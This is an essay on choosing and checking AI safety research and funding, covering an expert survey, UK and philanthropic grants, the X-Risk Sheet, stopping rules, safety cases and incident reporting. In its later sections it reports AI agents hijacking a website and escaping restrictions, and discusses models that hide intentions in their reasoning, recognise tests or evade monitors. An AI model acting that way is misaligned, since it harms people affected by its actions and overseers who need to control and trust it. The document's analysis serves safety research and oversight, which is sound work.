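In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which technical research to fund first. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. They received 53 responses between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving an area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an additional $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

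The team multiplied each area's average scores to measure its promise. The table shows the top six areas, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting what abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
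| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding capabilities that a model hides or nobody has measured | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The top-ranked area's importance score came from three people. If one of them had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to third place. The team left another 29 areas out of the ranking because they had too few ratings. The sixth-place result, based on 16 ratings, deserves more confidence than the first-place result.

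The researchers also chose which categories to rate, and the team had recruited many of them because they had written important papers in those areas. All but one respondent found at least one area both important and tractable. Since people tend to work on what they think matters, this result is less encouraging if many were rating their own subjects. The team couldn't check whether they were, because the answers were anonymous.

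The broad patterns in the ranking are more useful than the exact order. Nine of the top 15 areas involved evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, while classical machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom. Every area on interactions among several AI systems reached the top 30, which suggests that some technical researchers share Critch's interest in such interactions. One respondent feared that research on forecasting new abilities would also help developers build them.

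Multiplying the scores doesn't measure marginal value, though the formula looks similar, because a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much risk reduction as a rating of 2. The scale also starts at 1, so an area that everyone considered useless for safety could still score 5 out of 25 if money would clearly advance it. The team didn't ask about neglectedness separately, but its tractability question partly captures it, because an additional $10 million usually achieves less in a crowded field.

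That question also disadvantages slow or expensive research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Funders who relied on it could encourage the streetlighting that Wentworth criticises. Respondents rated access control for AI systems at 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. There was a similar gap for protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers that someone would need to copy it, and for getting a model to reveal what it really knows. If a five-year programme with a larger budget would raise access control's tractability score to 4.5, it would move to the top of the list. The team therefore recommends larger, coordinated programmes for AI security over two to five years, alongside quicker grants for evaluations and oversight tools.

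The survey can't show how to divide money between direct and systemic work, because the team deliberately excluded governance and the social side of AI. The absence of institutions from its ranking is therefore not evidence that they would rank low.

### Where the money goes

Britain is a useful case because it has funded both approaches under separate names. The AI Safety Institute, which runs the programmes, explained when it first announced grants for systemic work that it had concentrated on models until 2024.

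In October 2024, the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* announced a first phase of funding, worth £4 million of the £8.5 million promised in Seoul. More than 300 applicants competed, and 20 projects won up to £200,000 each, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The institute's *Grants* lists the projects as under way and applications as closed.

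The institute's larger Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute chose the first 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Divided among them, the total averages around £450,000 per project, more than twice the maximum grant for a systemic project.

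Much of the £27 million for alignment came from other funders, and the systemic grants were small awards to start a new field, so the almost sevenfold difference in funding does not show that the British government considers alignment that much more important. Both programmes funded roughly 7 per cent of applications, so neither lacked willing researchers.

Direct and systemic work also overlap a good deal. The systemic grants support a project on how AI systems should make hard choices and another on running models confidentially, both largely technical. The Alignment Project supports economists who study incentives and the design of institutions around AI. It also supports LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, one of the techniques that Dung and Mai found least exposed to shared weaknesses. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a similar reason for the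 company's contribution, saying that "uncorrelated work" by outsiders would become especially important if some methods failed to scale as expected.

In February the UK AI Security Institute planned to open a second funding round that summer. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Such changes are hardest on slow projects, whose researchers need to know that money will still be available in three years.

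Much larger sums followed in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported a further £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents.

| Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic grants, first phase | £4m | Protecting society and infrastructure |
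| Alignment Project, first round | £27m | Making AI systems do what people intend |
| AI Security Institute, additional money | £120m | Testing AI systems and developing technical standards |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
| National Cyber Shield and a new vulnerability centre | £130m | Improving cyber defences |
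| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Responding to rogue AI agents |
| AI Economics Institute, additional money | £23m | Studying effects on jobs, growth and living standards |

The biosecurity and cyber programmes together receive £295 million, more than ten times as much as the Alignment Project. They are systemic in that they work outside the model to defend society, and much of their benefit doesn't depend on forecasting AI correctly. Better disease surveillance, for example, would also help in a natural pandemic. But the programmes would do little to stop companies from racing or to preserve people's influence over an automated economy, so the increase doesn't cover every kind of systemic work.

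Private money can change the balance quickly. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a single philanthropic grant to Resolution, which works on technical alignment. Resolution will receive $108 million, and another $52 million if it meets conditions on hiring and needs the computing power. At the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, the full grant is worth about £120 million, as much as the institute's extra money and more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution hopes either to speed up progress on alignment or to find evidence of why it is hard. Such evidence could also be valuable if other funders used it to decide where to put their money.

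Neglectedness is the easiest of the three scores to measure and the quickest to go out of date. A funder who decided in 2025 that alignment was badly neglected would need to check again after a grant of that size, as would one who decided that biosecurity was neglected before the British announcement.

Researchers, officials and AI company staff met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the result. A similar group had chosen three broad areas the year before: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. The 2026 group added a fourth, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They did not say what share of the funding each area should receive.

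Their account of individual problems gives more guidance. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough unless developers had stronger incentives to use them. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, they considered the science fairly mature and thought the main obstacle was getting companies to adopt common standards. Another technical paper on detection may achieve less there than a rule requiring companies to use the tools they have.

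For loss of control, by contrast, the group wanted tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A regulator can't require companies to use a reliable test that nobody has invented, so technical work could be the weaker side there. For powerful models that anyone can download, the group doubted that prevention would be reliable once the weights were public, so it put more emphasis on resilience. A funder could reasonably support institutions for the first problem, technical research for loss of control and outside defences for downloadable models, without deciding which approach is best for AI risk as a whole.

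## What checks can a researcher or funder use against short-sighted choices?

Someone who has picked an important problem can still pick a poor project. The method may work only on today's models, or the project may drag on because nobody decided what would count as failure. Researchers and funders can catch some of these mistakes early with a few written checks, though there is little evidence about how well the checks work.

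### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk (existential risk) Sheet, a questionnaire that researchers complete about their own work. Seven of its 15 questions need a written answer. The other eight are checkboxes, and each tick is a warning sign.

| | What the researcher writes or ticks | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the work should reduce existential risk | Sets out the argument, ideally with objections and what would change the researcher's mind |
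| 2 | The hazards, weaknesses or failures it affects directly | Ties the work to a particular danger, such as deceptive AI |
| 3 | The contributing factors it affects | Gives credit for indirect benefits, such as better audits |
| 4 | A future scenario in which it prevents sudden, large-scale loss of life, or at least does a lot of good | Separates preventing catastrophe from being useful |
| 5 | Tick if the result rests on strong theoretical assumptions or exact settings, or nobody has shown it on leading models or tasks | Fragile results are less likely to influence how AI develops |
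| 6 | Tick if no practical system could do much better than people at the task | A future human-level AI could make the work obsolete |
| 7 | Tick if the method relies heavily on hand-built features, expert supervision or human reliability | People make mistakes, and hand-built methods tend to lose to more general ones |
| 8 | Tick if the method costs much capability or economic value | Competing companies may not use it unless the law requires it |
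| 9 | How it improves safety more than general capabilities | Makes the researcher defend the balance |
| 10 | One way it could speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer | Makes the researcher argue against the project |
| 11 | Tick if it advances a task that capabilities researchers already work on | Suggests a capabilities externality |
| 12 | Tick if it helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency | Suggests the same, even for a new task |
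| 13 | Tick if general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do the task | The work may be improving general intelligence |
| 14 | Tick if safety improves along with, or because of, other capabilities | Safety might have improved anyway |
| 15 | Any remaining uncertainty | Leaves room to explain a tick |

No single answer settles whether a project is worthwhile, and some answers conflict. Hendrycks and Mazeika give adversarial training as one example, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it. This made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train. The result is reassuring on question 9, because the method doesn't improve general capabilities, but it raises a concern on question 8, because most companies would rather not accept lower accuracy and higher training costs.

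Question 10 can reveal side effects that readers wouldn't guess from a paper's title. In another example, researchers tested whether AI agents behave morally in text adventures. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, they made a language model generate text more efficiently, which also helps capabilities research. They judged the contribution minor because other tools already gave similar speedups.

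The weakness is that researchers assess their own work, often when they want to publish it or get a grant. A funder could ask a sceptical outsider to fill in the same sheet and then discuss the answers that differ.

Some researchers used the sheet. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) includes a completed one, but Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote that paper. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) also includes one and is better evidence of outside interest. The announcement *neurips ml safety workshop 2022* offered $50,000 in prizes to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. These examples don't show how widely the sheet spread. Hendrycks and Mazeika provide completed examples but no trial of whether the sheet leads people to choose better projects.

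### Writing down how the work would help

Questions 2 and 3 are a good start for a theory of impact because they separate the direct and indirect routes. Suppose a team wants to build a tool that detects when a model recognises a test. Directly, the tool might flag a suspicious result, leading the company's testers to discount it and executives to delay the release until they have a better test. Indirectly, other companies might adopt the tool, and regulators might then expect evidence that a model didn't behave differently because it recognised the test.

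A researcher or funder should identify who has to act at each step and what would show that they hadn't. If testers see the warning but executives release the model anyway, the direct route has failed, however accurate the tool is. Keeping the routes separate also stops a team from explaining away every disappointing result on one route with a vague hope about the other.

A completed form can still be too vague to check. When asked which hazards or failures the work affects directly, *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* answers that it clarifies the preconditions for any real solution. It is hard to imagine a result that would prove this wrong. The forecasting paper is more specific. It names highly persuasive or manipulative AI as a hazard, and suggests that better decisions could reduce conflict and so make weaponised AI less likely. A funder could then ask which institution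 would use the forecasts and how to tell whether its decisions had improved.

### Measuring the side effect

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves safety, then measuring whether people can use it to increase general capabilities. They suggest measuring capabilities with ordinary indicators, such as accuracy at recognising images or scores in video games. The cleanest comparison is between two copies of a model trained identically except that only one uses the new method.

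Some of the safety gain may simply come from greater capability, as with model C in the earlier comparison. If *b* is how much safety usually improves for each extra point of capability, then

extra safety = change in safety score − b × change in capability score

Suppose the method raises the number of dangerous requests that a model catches from 70 to 82 in 100, and raises its general capability score from 60 to 64. If models usually catch half a request more per 100 for each extra point of capability, the higher score accounts for 2 of the 12 additional catches, and the method itself accounts for the other 10.

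This check measures only what the method did in one experiment. Someone else might find a more powerful use for it, so a funder could also pay an engineer to spend a week trying to raise capabilities with it. Neither check would show whether the method makes a product attractive enough to draw heavy investment, which was the main worry about RLHF.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have spent years on a project can usually find a reason to continue. A *stopping rule* commits them, before they see the results, to ending or redirecting the work if they get a particular result. It should name the measure, the threshold, the date and the person who decides. For the test-recognition tool, the researchers might agree to switch to another method if, by next June, the tool still misses more than half of the test-aware models built by an outside team.

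Choosing the measure in advance matters because luck can rescue a useless method. If it has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck, and the team tries ten independent tests, the chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

Stopping rules also end some good projects. Suppose 20 out of 100 projects are worth continuing, and 70 per cent of the good projects pass a first-year test, compared with 20 per cent of the poor ones. The funder will continue 14 good projects and 16 poor ones. This raises the share of good projects from 20 to 47 per cent, but it also ends six good ones. Good projects that need longer than a funder's usual two years are the most likely to be ended, unless the first-year test is based on signs of progress rather than a finished method.

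Success can be a reason to change direction too. A team that set out to make a hidden problem visible might agree to move on once company leaders are working on it.

AI companies have written rules of this kind for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three developers' policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI has also adopted a rule for individual alerts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule is well designed because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

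A company can rewrite its own rule about when to stop if stopping becomes expensive, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Funders have more control over the projects they support, because they can pay in instalments and withhold the next one.

### Safety cases

Deciding whether a whole AI system is safe enough requires both test results and facts about the people who run it. In a *safety case*, a company uses evidence to argue, claim by claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

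The developer begins with one main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Suppose a company claims that its staff can use a new coding agent without it causing serious damage. That might require a monitor that notices harmful actions and staff who respond before the damage is done. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and staff respond in time to 60 per cent of its alerts, they stop 57 per cent. A perfect monitor would raise this only to 60 per cent, while getting staff to respond in time to 95 per cent of alerts would raise it to about 90 per cent. A report on the monitor alone would not show that staff response is the larger problem.

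In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, published a critique of how AI developers and alignment researchers use safety cases. They mainly object that the safety case usually comes after development, to justify a release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one step in showing that it is safe. A company that relies on tests of a finished model is mostly arguing that it looked for problems and didn't find any. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with decisions such as which data to use and whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read, and to continue until the company retires the system.

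They also object to a suggestion they find in earlier work on AI safety cases, that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a very capable and opaque system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it. That follows from the coding-agent example, since even a good monitor is of little use if nobody responds to what it flags.

They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks safety cases worsen people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply describes how good companies would behave, whereas Greenblatt worries about what happens when the people writing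 the argument want it to succeed.

British safety regulation requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle could help with existential risks, where even a tiny chance of catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite. But somebody still has to decide what cost would be disproportionate to preventing human extinction.

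The critique shows convincingly that AI companies use the name but have adopted little of the practice. It provides less evidence about how many accidents the full practice would prevent, because it relies on established methods in other industries and doesn't compare accident rates with and without them.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes the case for safety harder to establish than in aviation or nuclear power.

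The technical advice covers several failures that worry alignment researchers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which that recognition blocks further progress. It also recommends keeping a model's written reasoning hidden from automated graders, since training might otherwise teach the model to hide its intentions there, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

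Several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

This partly answers the complaint about late justification, because the argument has to exist while the model is still in training. The guidelines don't cover deployment, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slow releases. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back, but news of that decision came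 out on the day OpenAI proposed the guidelines, so the example is weak evidence that safety cases changed anything.

OpenAI also writes the case, and its own managers hold the vetoes. Outside assessors could provide a stronger check. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an agreement under which six people from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

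- training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none could read the company's internal messages. She values conversations with employees because they reveal blind spots. Assessors who mostly check claims agreed in advance may miss a hazard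 that the safety case leaves out.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and its chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold, so developers would have to rely heavily on the other tests.

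### Anomaly detection under these checks

Hendrycks and Mazeika completed a sheet for their own anomaly-detection method, Outlier Exposure. A detector might reduce risk directly by revealing AI systems that are colluding, a model with unexpected goals or a person misusing a model. In their scenario for question 4, weapons of mass destruction have become easier to obtain, and a detector flags suspicious activity before anyone uses them. They add that the method helps indirectly with audits and the study of near misses.

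Progress on the project looks measurable, since researchers can show a detector unfamiliar examples, count its mistakes and check whether the model has become more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika recognised that the work might improve *active learning*, in which a model helps to choose the examples it learns from, but they had seen little crossover between the two. Capability scores would not reveal another danger they mention under question 10, that a totalitarian government could use detectors to entrench its power.

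Whether better detectors reduce alarm fatigue depends on how rare the danger is. Suppose AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A detector that catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would produce nine real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, and staff would soon stop checking them. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent, there would be about 100 false alerts, and roughly one alert in twelve would be real.

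The least certain step on the direct route is detecting a capable system that is trying to look normal. A funder could set a stopping rule based on how well a detector catches hidden misbehaviour instead of how well it spots unusual pictures. One team would train models to misbehave while their actions looked ordinary, and another would try to catch them while allowed only a fixed number of false alarms. If the detector did no better than a simple review of the agents' actions, the funder would redirect the money. A good result could support a safety case, but only alongside evidence that staff investigate the alerts.

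### A scheme for reporting AI incidents

A funder might consider a scheme in which AI companies report accidents and near misses to a central body, which analyses them and warns other companies. The scheme's direct effect on risk is weak, because a report doesn't repair a model. Its indirect effect is much stronger. Hendrycks and Mazeika include incident reports, audits and the study of near misses among the contributing factors they suggest for question 3. Such a scheme could prevent the kind of failure that preceded Three Mile Island, when information about valve failures went unshared for years.

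Reporting incidents to a central body would do little to increase general capabilities, though attackers might learn from detailed reports how an AI agent escaped its restrictions. The central body could send the details to other developers first and publish them after the problem is fixed.

The scheme would earn ticks at questions 7 and 8, because it relies on people to report honestly and reporting can embarrass a company. Recent events suggest that both concerns are serious. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory safety rules, including incident reporting. It also reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. California later sued the company, and the state's attorney general said 80 incidents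 showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation in a lawsuit, but the German case alone shows why a voluntary scheme could miss important incidents.

The number of reports would be a poor measure of success, since it could rise if accidents became more common or if companies became more honest. A better check would compare a company's reports with incidents that outsiders found independently. If investigators found 40 incidents at a company and it had already reported ten of them, it might be reporting about a quarter of its incidents. The true share could be lower, because conspicuous incidents are easier to find and harder to conceal.

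Reporting helps only if somebody acts on it, so the central body should also track how often a warning leads another company to change a safeguard. The funder might agree to redesign the scheme if no company has made such a change within two years of the start of reporting. Counting the two years from the grant award would be unfair if the scheme needed a new law before reporting could begin.
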